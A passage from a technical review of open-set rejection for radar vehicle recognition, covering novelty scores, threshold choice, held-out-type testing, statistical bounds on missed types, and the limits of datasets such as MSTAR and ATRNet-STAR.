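For images that could only show a known class, D is zero and R equals π, so a sample of such images gives an estimate of π. Suppose π is 0.9 and an image has an R of 1.9. Then D is (1.9 − 0.9) / 0.1, or 10, so using R in place of D would greatly understate how novel the image is. Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies any error in R by ten.

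This estimator worked well when the field images contained the same unseen classes as the test. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it was the best method on five of seven outside collections, even though only 10% of the field images came from unseen classes. When the test used different unseen classes, it was best in only three of ten comparisons. Video collected before an opponent introduces a new decoy may therefore be of little use for rejecting that decoy.

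### SIRC

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) starts from a problem with using novelty scores alone. A standard novelty benchmark penalises a score for rejecting any image of a known class, even one that the classifier would have mislabelled and an operator would want rejected.

With each threshold set to accept 95% of correctly labelled known images, the energy score accepted 70% of mislabelled known images and confidence accepted 52%. On one collection, energy appeared better at detecting unseen classes because it rated mislabelled known images as more familiar than confidence did. It separated unseen images from correctly labelled ones no better than confidence did.

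Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), keeps confidence as the main score and adjusts it with a second one. If S is a score that is higher for more familiar images, SIRC rejects when

(1 − p) × (1 + exp(−b(S − a))) > t.

The builder sets a to three standard deviations below the average S of known images, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. Setting these values requires no unseen examples. For an image with an average S, the multiplier is 1.05, so the decision depends almost entirely on confidence. The multiplier rises to 2 when S is three standard deviations below average, and to 21 when S is six standard deviations below.

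On a network trained with 200 ImageNet classes, adding the subspace score to confidence reduced the average acceptance of unseen images from 43% to 35%. Acceptance of random noise fell from 57% to 11%, while acceptance of mislabelled known images stayed at 52%. Acceptance of unseen classes chosen to resemble the known ones was 60% with or without the subspace score.

Multiplication has a weakness that a sum or a separate threshold avoids. SIRC assumes that unseen inputs tend to have lower confidence, but inputs from the far class in the numerical example get almost perfect confidence. At a reading of 10, 1 − p is about 10⁻¹⁴. If S is the negative distance to the nearer class mean, the multiplier is only about 500, so the product is still practically zero. SIRC would therefore label the vehicle B, while the simple distance rule would reject it.

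Narasimhan and colleagues also point out that the best rule does not have SIRC's multiplicative form. A builder who uses SIRC should keep a separate limit on the novelty score to catch very unfamiliar inputs that are classified with high confidence.

### One score against two

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, March 2026) compared using one score with using two. Li, Sha and colleagues paired confidence with each of 18 other scores and accepted an image only if it passed both thresholds. They measured the F1 score and the area under the risk-coverage curve, counting any label given to an unseen image as an error in both.

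The table compares confidence alone with the best pair for each measure. F1 depends on how many unseen images a test contains, so near and far results are not directly comparable.

| Known classes | Unseen classes | F1, confidence alone | F1, best pair | Reduction in area under the risk curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 67.4 | 67.7 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 57.0 | 59.2 | 15% |
| ImageNet | Near | 70.6 | 70.7 | 6% |
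| ImageNet | Far | 79.1 | 79.6 | 21% |

As in the batch of 1,000, adding a second score clearly reduced risk on far unseen classes but helped only slightly on near ones. The one exception was a newer network, DINOv3, for which the best pair of scores improved F1 more on near classes (1.4 points) than on far ones (1.0 points).

The comparison cannot favour a single score over a pair. The researchers search every pair of thresholds, including thresholds so low that a test never rejects anything, and keep the best result. A pair can therefore always match either of its scores used alone, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Some of that improvement may be chance, because the search uses the test images themselves.

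A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues is more useful to a builder because they chose thresholds on one unseen set and tested them on another. The known classes came from CIFAR-100, and the unseen sets were CIFAR-10 for choosing the thresholds and handwritten digits for testing them. The novelty score was ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before calculating a score such as energy.

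| Test | F1, thresholds carried over | F1, thresholds chosen on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Novelty | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With thresholds carried over from a different unseen set, the two tests together still did 1.1 points better than the novelty test alone. But those thresholds made the pair 5.9 points worse than it was with thresholds tuned for the right set, a loss more than five times the gain from adding the second test. The novelty test alone, with its threshold chosen on the digits, would have easily beaten the pair with carried-over thresholds.

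The best confidence threshold was 0.93 when the unseen images came from CIFAR-10 and 0.37 when they were digits. CIFAR-10 resembles CIFAR-100, so a strict confidence threshold helped to reject it. The novelty score could reject most of the digits on its own, so a strict threshold mainly removed correct labels. A builder who tunes on a single type of decoy risks choosing thresholds that work poorly on others, and can reduce that risk by choosing thresholds that work acceptably across several different unseen sets.

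On near classes, better training also helped more than adding a second score. Li and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 network on more varied images and averaged its weights over the course of training, among other changes. With confidence alone, these changes raised F1 from 67.4 to 70.7 on near classes and from 57.0 to 61.4 on far ones. Adding the best novelty score then raised F1 to 64.8 on far classes but added only 0.1 on near ones.

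### The order of the tests

If the system issues a label only when an input passes both tests, the order of the tests cannot change which inputs get labels. The order can change the reason the operator sees for a rejection, and a badly designed first step can prevent the second test from running.

An accept-first system first checks whether one class fits well enough to justify a label, then sorts the remaining inputs into ambiguous and novel. This works only if the first check measures how well the class fits in absolute terms. If it uses confidence alone, the system labels a reading of 10 as B before the novelty test can reject it.

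A reject-first system starts with the novelty test, then checks the inputs that pass for ambiguity. Li and colleagues describe their two thresholds in this order. A mixture-first system starts by checking whether several classes fit about equally well.

In the batch, no reading fails both tests, so reject-first and mixture-first systems give identical outputs. But if the builder tightens the novelty cut-off to 1.84 standard deviations, readings between 1.84 and 2.16 fail both tests. A reject-first system would call them unknown, while a mixture-first system would report "A or B". Either could be right, since such a reading could come from a known class or from an unseen class between A and B, so the system should show both flags.

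The people who handle rejected objects need to know whether each one was ambiguous or unknown. Xia and Bouganis suggest that there may be no need to distinguish the two kinds of rejection, because the system should withhold a label in both cases. That is true if the only aim is to limit wrong labels.

In the batch, the two tests reject 114 objects. The ambiguity test accounts for 62, of which 61 are known vehicles that a second look might identify. The novelty test accounts for 52, of which 51 belong to unseen classes. An analyst searching for new equipment could review only those 52, but would have to review all 114 if the system put every rejection in one queue. A system that uses a weighted sum can preserve this distinction by reporting the error probability and the novelty term separately.

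### Combined rejection at the Air Force Institute of Technology

Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology combined the two kinds of rejection in the 2000s. *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets* (Albrecht, 2005) extended Laine's method, which sets thresholds without assigning penalties to errors, to include vehicles outside the training library. The system's builder searches for thresholds that satisfy every performance limit that military users specify.

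Albrecht compared classifiers by the share of possible settings that were acceptable. In some cases, this was 25% for a classifier that modelled a sequence of observations and 1% for one that matched templates. A larger acceptable region makes a small mistake in setting a threshold less likely to break one of the limits.

Judging by Turnbaugh's description, his test for out-of-library vehicles would miss any that the classifier labelled confidently. The test ignored the largest class probability, added up the next few, and treated a high total as a sign of an out-of-library vehicle. In Turnbaugh's example, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, so the total is 0.1, which is exactly one minus the confidence. The test therefore closely resembled a confidence threshold.

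Friend, another researcher at the institute, used different measurements for the two tests. For non-declarations, his system calculated the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. For out-of-library vehicles, it used the squared Mahalanobis distance to the best-matching template. The limit for each class was usually the largest distance among its correctly identified training examples. One odd training example could therefore set the limit for a whole class, and collecting more examples could raise that limit but never lower it.

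Turnbaugh kept two separate tests but changed both. His non-declaration test compares the gap between the best two similarity scores with the range of all the scores. If the best two are 0.48 and 0.42 and the lowest is 0.01, the gap is 0.06 and the range is 0.47. The gap is then about 13% of the range, so the system issues a label if it requires 10% but withholds it if it requires 20%. The test avoids estimating class probabilities.

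The out-of-library test uses a separate neural network for each of ten listed vehicles, trained with the other nine as examples of vehicles to reject. The classifier first picks a label, and the network for that label then checks it. An out-of-library result overrides every other output, including a non-declaration.

These networks did badly on their own. Turnbaugh tested each with 360 radar profiles of its own vehicle and 1,800 of five unlisted ones. The published counts for the better of his two designs imply that it flagged 95% of the unlisted vehicles' profiles but also 91% of those from its own vehicle. Its overall accuracy was 80.6%, below the 83.3% it would have achieved by flagging every profile, although Turnbaugh called the results "very favorable".

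He then tested the complete system on the ten listed and five unlisted vehicles. Under normal operating conditions, the radar pointed down at 6° to 8° in both training and testing. Under extended conditions, the test data came from 10°. The system combined several looks at each vehicle from neighbouring angles. Each cell below gives the share of unlisted vehicles flagged, then the declaration rate, which is how often the classifier issued a label. Both methods combine two radar channels.

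| Looks | Friend, normal | Turnbaugh, normal | Friend, extended | Turnbaugh, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40%, 99% | 70%, 56% | 29%, 56% | 59%, 57% |
| 5 | 49%, 99% | 86%, 59% | 35%, 58% | 78%, 70% |
| 10 | 50%, 98% | 95%, 72% | 36%, 68% | 88%, 71% |

Under normal conditions, Turnbaugh's system flagged many more unlisted vehicles but issued far fewer labels, a trade-off he acknowledged. The extended conditions allow a better comparison because the declaration rates are closer. His system still flagged about twice as many unlisted vehicles under those conditions.

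Two things make the advantage less certain. His accuracy figures leave out listed vehicles that the system wrongly flagged as out-of-library, so the figures could be high even if the system made this mistake often. He also tuned the settings in trials that included the five unlisted vehicles, so a sixth unlisted vehicle might have been harder to detect.

Taking more looks can weaken a novelty test. Leap (2008) replicated Friend's distance test in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*. According to Turnbaugh, the share of unlisted vehicles flagged on one radar channel fell from 70% with one look to 59% with ten. A radar profile can change sharply when the angle shifts by one degree, so averaging distances over several angles can make the correct vehicle look unfamiliar while a wrong one stays within its limit. Leap also gave the out-of-library test its own non-declaration region,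 for vehicles that the system cannot clearly place inside or outside the library.

Changing the viewing angle by only 2° to 4° made both methods flag fewer of the same unlisted vehicles. The share flagged fell by 7 to 14 percentage points at every number of looks in the table.

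## Testing rejection on vehicle types held out of training

Turnbaugh tuned and tested his system on the same five unlisted vehicles. A fair test of rejection needs enough vehicle types that were not used to build or tune the system, and a separate result for each type.

### Dividing up the vehicles

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, points out that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Holding out images is therefore not enough, and holding out individual vehicles is stricter. On the MSTAR radar images, a network in *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) correctly labelled 90.5% of images of vehicles whose serial numbers were in the training set, but 84.1% of images of other vehicles.

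That comparison concerns coverage and accuracy on known types. To measure rejection, the tester has to hold out whole types. With 40 types available, the division might look like this:

| Group | Types | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 24 | Training, with separate individual vehicles for setting thresholds and for testing |
| Training confusers | 4 | Examples that the system learns to reject |
| Tuning | 4 | Choosing the novelty score and its settings |
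| Final test | 8 | One test after the builder has fixed everything |

The work then goes in order:

1. Decide the correct output for each type, including whether a variant counts as its parent.
2. Train on the known types and the training confusers.
3. Choose the novelty score using the tuning types, and set the thresholds.
4. Freeze the system and run the final test once.
5. Move different types into the final group, retrain and repeat. Five rounds of eight would test each of the 40 types once.

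*AgriSense* (2026), a study of plant-disease recognition, shows one way to freeze a threshold without using images from unseen classes. Its system accepts an image if the confidence is at least the fifth percentile of confidence on validation images from known classes. The study also warns that accepting 95% of validation images does not guarantee accepting 95% of new ones.

The tuning and final groups each need both near and far types. *ICONIC-444* (2026), an image collection for testing novelty detection, keeps near and far classes separate and adds 25 kinds of artificial fault, such as camera failures and transmission errors. It takes 500 test images from each near and far class, so no class dominates the average. But all six of its validation classes are far classes. A builder who tuned on those alone could easily choose settings that fail to reject near types.

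Repeated experiments must change which types are held out, not just the network's random starting weights. Shaya left ten vehicle types at a time out of the training images for one radar angle. Accuracy on those types at that angle ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%, and most of the variation came from which ten he left out. In *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), one version of OpenMax rejected an average of 59% of images of unknown organisms over five experiments, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Its accuracy on known organisms had a standard deviation of less than one point. A single experiment could therefore have given a misleading rejection rate even if its accuracy was close to the average.

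Someone evaluating a finished system usually can't retrain it, so they need images of vehicle types that have never been in the developers' data. An independent body therefore has to collect these images and keep them secret.

### One result for each type

The US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board described such a test in a 2005 report (Dougherty 2005, in *Automatic Target Recognition*). A third party evaluated several developers' radar algorithms on images the developers had not seen. The test included 12 target types and 15 confuser vehicles, with several backgrounds, partly hidden vehicles, and turrets and hatches in different positions.

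At a setting that found 90% of the targets, the algorithms correctly named 85% of those they found. They also gave a target's name to 50% of the confusers, including 90% of those about the same size as a target.

The two rates imply that at most 56% of the confusers were target-sized, since 90% of that share would account for the entire overall rate of 50%. If only 10% had been target-sized and the algorithms had rejected all the others, the overall rate would have been 9%. That result would have seemed quite good, even though the algorithms would have been no better at rejecting a vehicle that looked like a target.

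These algorithms are more than twenty years old, so their rates don't indicate how well current systems perform. The test was more demanding than many recent ones. Dougherty wrote that most development and testing failed to explore the rejection of non-targets.

The hypothetical trial from the first section shows what a useful report contains. That system had a coverage of 90%, a selective risk of 2% on known classes and a false acceptance rate of 25%. Suppose its 200 unseen-class images came from five types, with 40 images of each:

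| Unseen type | Images given a known label | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Bus | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Civilian lorry | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| New howitzer | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Decoy | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| All | 50 of 200 | 25% |

The system hardly ever rejects the decoy, but the last row doesn't show this. If the tester added 800 images of empty fields and the system rejected them all, the pooled acceptance rate would fall to 5%. The system might then pass a test requiring 95% rejection while still accepting 95% of the decoys.

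*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, written mostly by researchers at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, shows how easily a novelty test rejects irrelevant images. The paper reports novelty results for four of 50 networks trained on simulated radar images with added noise. The nearest-neighbour threshold was intended to reject 1% of such images. The test rejected all 7,200 photographs of small household-sized objects and all 7,200 images of random noise. If a tester added 600 images of an unseen tank and the system accepted them all, the pooled rejection rate would still be 96%.

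The same threshold also rejected 16% to 32% of real radar images of the ten known vehicle types, depending on the network. When the radar looked down at about 30° instead of 14° to 17°, the threshold rejected 82% to 96% of images of two known types. A system can therefore score perfectly on irrelevant images while rejecting many vehicles it should identify.

Rejection also did not track accuracy. The networks labelled clean simulated images well, even though the novelty test flagged between 48% and 92% of them. At 30°, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. The tester should therefore count how many rejected images the classifier would have labelled correctly.

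Choosing a system by its overall accuracy, with "unknown" counted as one more class, can also mean picking one that rejects fewer unknowns. In the plankton tests, OpenMax had an overall accuracy of 88.0% with one network and 88.6% with another, but the second rejected fewer unknown organisms on average, 59% compared with 67%. These differences are within the variation between experiments.

### What AUROC and false acceptance at 95% coverage hide

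Two systems with the same AUROC can perform very differently once a threshold is set. Suppose two systems each have an AUROC of 0.9, and the first system's scores for known and unseen vehicles follow normal curves of equal width. At 95% coverage, it accepts 43% of unseen vehicles. The second system is tested on ten equally common unseen types. It ranks nine of them as more novel than every known vehicle and the tenth as more familiar than every known vehicle. At the same coverage, it accepts only 10% of unseen vehicles, but these include every vehicle of the tenth type.

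*Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) found that AUROC and detection at a fixed threshold gave sharply different results. It based its conclusions on the share of unseen inputs that a detector flagged while accepting 95% of known ones. It said that a detector with a high AUROC but low detection at this threshold "is not a usable safety gate".

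False acceptance at 95% coverage is closer to what an operator will experience, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted known vehicles are labeled correctly, or whether the system rejects most vehicles of a rare type. Published figures also usually rely on a threshold set on the test's own known images, as *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) notes, which guarantees 95% coverage. In use, the threshold comes from earlier images and coverage may be much lower, as in the radar experiment above.

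In *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection, a distance threshold of 39.5 gave an F1 score of 82.0% on validation data but 34.3% on test data. The researchers measured distances from a reference built from the genuine coughs in the validation set. Those coughs averaged a distance of 30.8, below the threshold, but genuine coughs in the test set averaged 44.7, so the system rejected many of them.

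Some researchers avoid the threshold problem by comparing scores at a fixed false acceptance rate. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports the share of known images that a system accepts and labels correctly when it accepts 5% of images from unseen classes. It argues against setting a threshold on images from a different data set, because those images may have little to do with the boundary between the known and unseen classes under test. This is reasonable when comparing scores. But a builder has to choose a threshold before the system meets the unseen vehicles, so a test of a complete system should include the errors that a poor choice causes.

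A score's results on one collection are also a poor guide to its results on another. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, the Mahalanobis distance had a false acceptance rate of 96% when the known classes came from ImageNet and 0% when they were types of land in satellite images. A builder should therefore test on images from the intended sensor, even if one score clearly wins a published comparison.

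### How the mix of vehicles changes the share of wrong labels

Suppose a fraction π of the vehicles in the field comes from unseen classes. Let C be the coverage, r the selective risk on known classes and F the false acceptance rate. Then

share of labels that are wrong = ((1 − π)Cr + πF) / ((1 − π)C + πF).

The numerator adds the wrong labels on known vehicles to the labels on unseen ones, and the denominator counts all the labels. With a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 2%, the formula gives:

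| Unseen share of vehicles | Wrong labels if F is 25% | Wrong labels if F is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 23% | 7% |
| 90% | 72% | 35% |

Every row describes the same system. A test in which 10% of vehicles are unseen would make it look fairly safe, but on a road where 90% of vehicles are civilian types missing from the training data, most of its labels would be wrong. A tester who doesn't know π should publish C, r and F separately so that users can calculate the result for their own area. F also depends on which unseen types are common there, which is another reason to give a rate for each type.

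Searching large areas makes the problem worse. In the Air Force test, the algorithms found 90% of targets but raised about one false alarm from natural clutter per square kilometre. At Dougherty's example search rate of 4,000 square kilometres an hour, with one target per 100 square kilometres, the system would find 36 targets and raise about 4,000 false alarms in an hour. At a stricter setting that found 50% of targets, false alarms fell to 0.02 per square kilometre, so the same search would find 20 targets and raise 80 false alarms.

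The mix of known and unseen images can also make one test result look better than another. Average precision, a common measure of how well a score ranks unseen images above known ones, roughly equals the unseen share of the test if the score ranks at random. *AgriSense* used two tests, with unseen shares of 1.3% and 18.5%. A random score would get about 0.013 on the first and 0.185 on the second, so the two results are not comparable.

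*Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) found that the mix of organisms in the water affected the best threshold and the best score. Adjusting the threshold to the expected mix helped only when the validation data represented that mix well. A military tester could repeat this calculation for several plausible mixes of vehicles on a road and check whether one threshold is acceptable for all of them.

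### How many held-out types are enough

The tester wants to know what share of other vehicle types the system would fail to reject. For that purpose, a test on several thousand images from five held-out types has a sample size of five, even if the system rejects every image.

First, the tester has to define a miss. A reasonable choice is to count a type as missed if the system accepts more than 10% of its images at the fixed threshold. Let q be the share of all future types that the system would miss. If the five types are a random sample of future types, the probability that the system misses none of them is (1 − q)⁵. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

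(1 − q)⁵ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45.

Even if the system rejected all five held-out types, it might still miss up to 45% of future types. If it missed one of the five, the bound would rise to 66%.

| Held-out types, all rejected | 95% upper bound on the share of types missed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Treating 5,000 images as independent would give a bound of 0.06%. At best, that figure limits the false acceptance rate for new images of the same five types, but it doesn't limit the rate for a sixth type.

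*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) is a typical published case. It divided 25 classes of drone radio signal into 20 known and five unseen. With only five unseen classes, a test's bound cannot be lower than 45%, however many recordings it has of each.

Assuming a random sample is optimistic, because testers use the vehicles they can get and an opponent may design a decoy specifically to pass the test. Closely related types also provide less information than the same number of varied types. If all five held-out types were tanks, testers would learn little about how well the system rejects unknown lorries.

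Rotating the held-out types increases the number of types tested as unknowns, but each round tests a newly trained system. The combined results therefore describe the method of building the system more than the delivered system. The rounds also share much of their training data, so their results aren't fully independent.

The number of images still matters for measuring the false acceptance rate on each type. If a system rejects all 40 independent images of a tractor, the upper bound on its false acceptance rate for tractors is 7%. Forty images of one tractor from neighbouring angles provide much less evidence. *AgriSense* estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of images from the same source, and a vehicle tester could likewise resample whole vehicles or flights. But resampling cannot replace the calculation for types, because every resample of five perfect results is also perfect.

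### MSTAR and SAMPLE

MSTAR, which the US military collected in the 1990s, is still the standard public collection of radar vehicle images. More than half of studies on radar target recognition rely on it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). MSTAR has 14,557 images at a resolution of 0.3 metres. Its ten vehicle types are the 2S1 howitzer, the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 armoured vehicles, the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer.

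These types allow some near and far tests. For a near test, a tester can hold out the T-72 while training on the T-62, or hold out the BTR-70 while training on the BTR-60. The bulldozer is less similar to the other types, so it can be held out for a far test. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) lists eight T-72 variants in a separate public set. These variants can count as known or unseen, depending on the mission.

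SAMPLE pairs 1,345 measured MSTAR images with simulations of the same scenes. It also has ten vehicle types, five of which are in the list above. The other five are American: the M1 and M60 tanks, the M2 fighting vehicle, the M35 truck and the M548 carrier. The vehicles appear only from directions between 10° and 80°. Liu and colleagues note that simulated images differ from real ones in their backgrounds, radar reflections and noise.

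The two collections have 15 vehicle types in total. Holding out all 15 would leave none for training, and even if a system rejected every one, the upper bound would be 18%.

The image backgrounds are a more serious limit. Most public MSTAR images come from one location. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image and trained a network on the remaining 16-pixel-wide border of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had reported the underlying problem as early as 2004.

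A novelty test could depend on the same clue. If each vehicle type stood on slightly different ground, the system might reject an unseen type because its ground was unfamiliar, then accept the same vehicle somewhere else. Shaya recommends publishing accuracy with the vehicle removed and with the background removed, and the same controls would work for rejection. If a novelty score still separates known from unseen types after the tester blanks out the vehicles, at least part of the result comes from the ground.

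The choice of confusers has also changed slowly. *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data* (Ramamoorthy and Casasent, 2004) classified the ten MSTAR types, including variants, and tested whether the system would reject confusers and patches of ground with no vehicle. Ramamoorthy and Casasent used features from the image's Fourier transform that stay the same when a vehicle shifts within the image. Two of their confusers were standard in earlier work, and they added two more. They also ran a test with eight targets and two confusers, which they described as the first of its kind to include variants.

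This design covered several of the cases a rejection test needs. But even if a system rejected all four confusers, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate across unknown vehicle types would be 53%. Flynn and colleagues were still using MSTAR vehicles as confusers in 2025. After two decades, researchers know which of these vehicles are hard to reject, and they may unintentionally favour methods that suit them.

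### Larger radar collections

ATRNet-STAR is the largest public radar collection for recognising vehicles. Liu and colleagues imaged 40 civilian vehicle types with radar in five scenes, looking down at angles from 15° to 60°. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The public release has 97,375 separate images.

The official guide, *高地·慧眼 ATRNet数据集 STAR 1.0 使用说明* (2025), lists splits by viewing angle, radar band and polarisation in which the same 40 types appear in training and testing. These splits measure how well a system recognises known types under new conditions, but not whether it rejects new types. A tester can make an open-set split by holding some types out of training. Holding out some of the 13 car types or 15 truck types would test rejection of vehicles similar to those in training, while holding out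 every bus and van would test rejection of less similar ones. The dataset contains no military vehicles, so it can be used to test a method but not a finished military recogniser.

The background still helps networks identify vehicles even when the data include more scenes. Shaya's network correctly identified 63% of vehicles that had been blanked out of the images, compared with 2.5% for guessing. When he trained it on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones, accuracy was only 23%, rising to 31% when the network was given only the vehicles. Tests of rejection should therefore include known vehicles in new scenes, because a novelty test may reject many of them.

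Differences in viewing angle can also make a test misleading. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 types had training images at both 15° and 60°, while ten had them only at 15°. At 60°, the network labeled 89.5% of images of the ten types as one of the 30. It seems to have learned that any image taken at 60° shows one of the types it was trained on at that angle. Shaya warns that such gaps in training data produce confident wrong labels. However, his network had no way to reject an image, and he did not report its confidence, so a novelty test might have caught some of these errors.

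In a rejection test, images of known and unseen vehicle types should cover the same range of depression angles. Otherwise, the system may respond to differences in angle rather than vehicle type. This is difficult to arrange with MSTAR because most of its public images were taken at 15° or 17°, and some types are missing at other angles.

*Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) uses FAST-Vehicle, a Chinese dataset of nine vehicle types imaged at several angles in March and July. The dataset is better suited to testing seasonal changes than to testing many unseen types.

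| Collection | Vehicle types | Conditions | Upper bound if the system rejected every type in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 10 | Grass, mostly at 15° and 17° | 26% |
| SAMPLE | 10 | Matched real and simulated images | 26% |
| FAST-Vehicle | 9 | Several angles, two seasons | 28% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 40 | Five scenes, 15° to 60°, civilian only | 7% |

None of these has the 59 types needed for a bound of 5%. Liu and colleagues list a simulated collection, IRIS-SAR, with 355 types of aircraft, ship and vehicle, but do not mark it as openly available. Simulation may be the only affordable way to test hundreds of types, but a system could reject simulated vehicles because they look simulated.

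### Faults in published tests

A reader can find many faults by checking how a study divided its data and where its threshold came from.

| Fault | How to spot it |
|---|---|
| Threshold chosen on the test images | The study uses a "best" or "optimal" threshold from the test's own results |
| Same unseen types used for tuning and testing | It gives a ratio for dividing unseen images but no separate lists of types |
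| Near-copies in training and test sets | It splits images at random, without keeping each vehicle or flight together |
| Only one choice of unseen types | It averages over random seeds but never changes the held-out types |
| Unseen images from a different source | The sensor, angle or location differs from that of the known images |
| "Unseen" types used in pretraining | It starts from a pretrained network without checking what that network learned from |
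| Only pooled results | It has no false acceptance rate for each type |

In their work on overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues split the images of each unknown class between validation and test sets in a ratio of 1 to 4. Any setting chosen on the validation set can therefore suit the same unknown classes that appear in the test. Li and colleagues' March 2026 experiment with carried-over thresholds showed how much this can inflate a result.

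Readers are less likely to notice that a study chose its threshold on the test images if the study describes the choice as part of measuring AUROC. Flynn and colleagues took their threshold from a ROC curve that appears to come from the test images, since no other set contained the unseen confusers. Someone building a recognition system could not choose a threshold this way before having images of the confusers.

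A single split can also favour one method. Cuellar and colleagues' infrared results changed considerably when they swapped tracked and wheeled vehicles between the known and unseen groups. The main comparison in *Threshold free Adaptive Open set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition* used one split of MSTAR, with the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 unseen. These are sensible choices for unseen types that resemble the known ones, but the split included no unseen types that were very different.

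The system in that study may also have rejected one held-out vehicle type less reliably than the pooled results suggest. The study reports 91.7% accuracy and 92.1% recall on 2,425 test images. If the recall is a plain average over the seven known classes and "unknown", these figures imply that the system accepted at least 9% of the images of held-out types, or about 55 of 587. If all 55 showed the BMP-2, the system would have accepted 28% of that vehicle's images.

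Readers should also compare image counts before comparing results. This study and Shaya's both used training images from MSTAR's 17° set and tested on all ten types at 15°, which are the standard MSTAR angles. But their test sets differed, with 2,425 images in one and 3,203 in the other.
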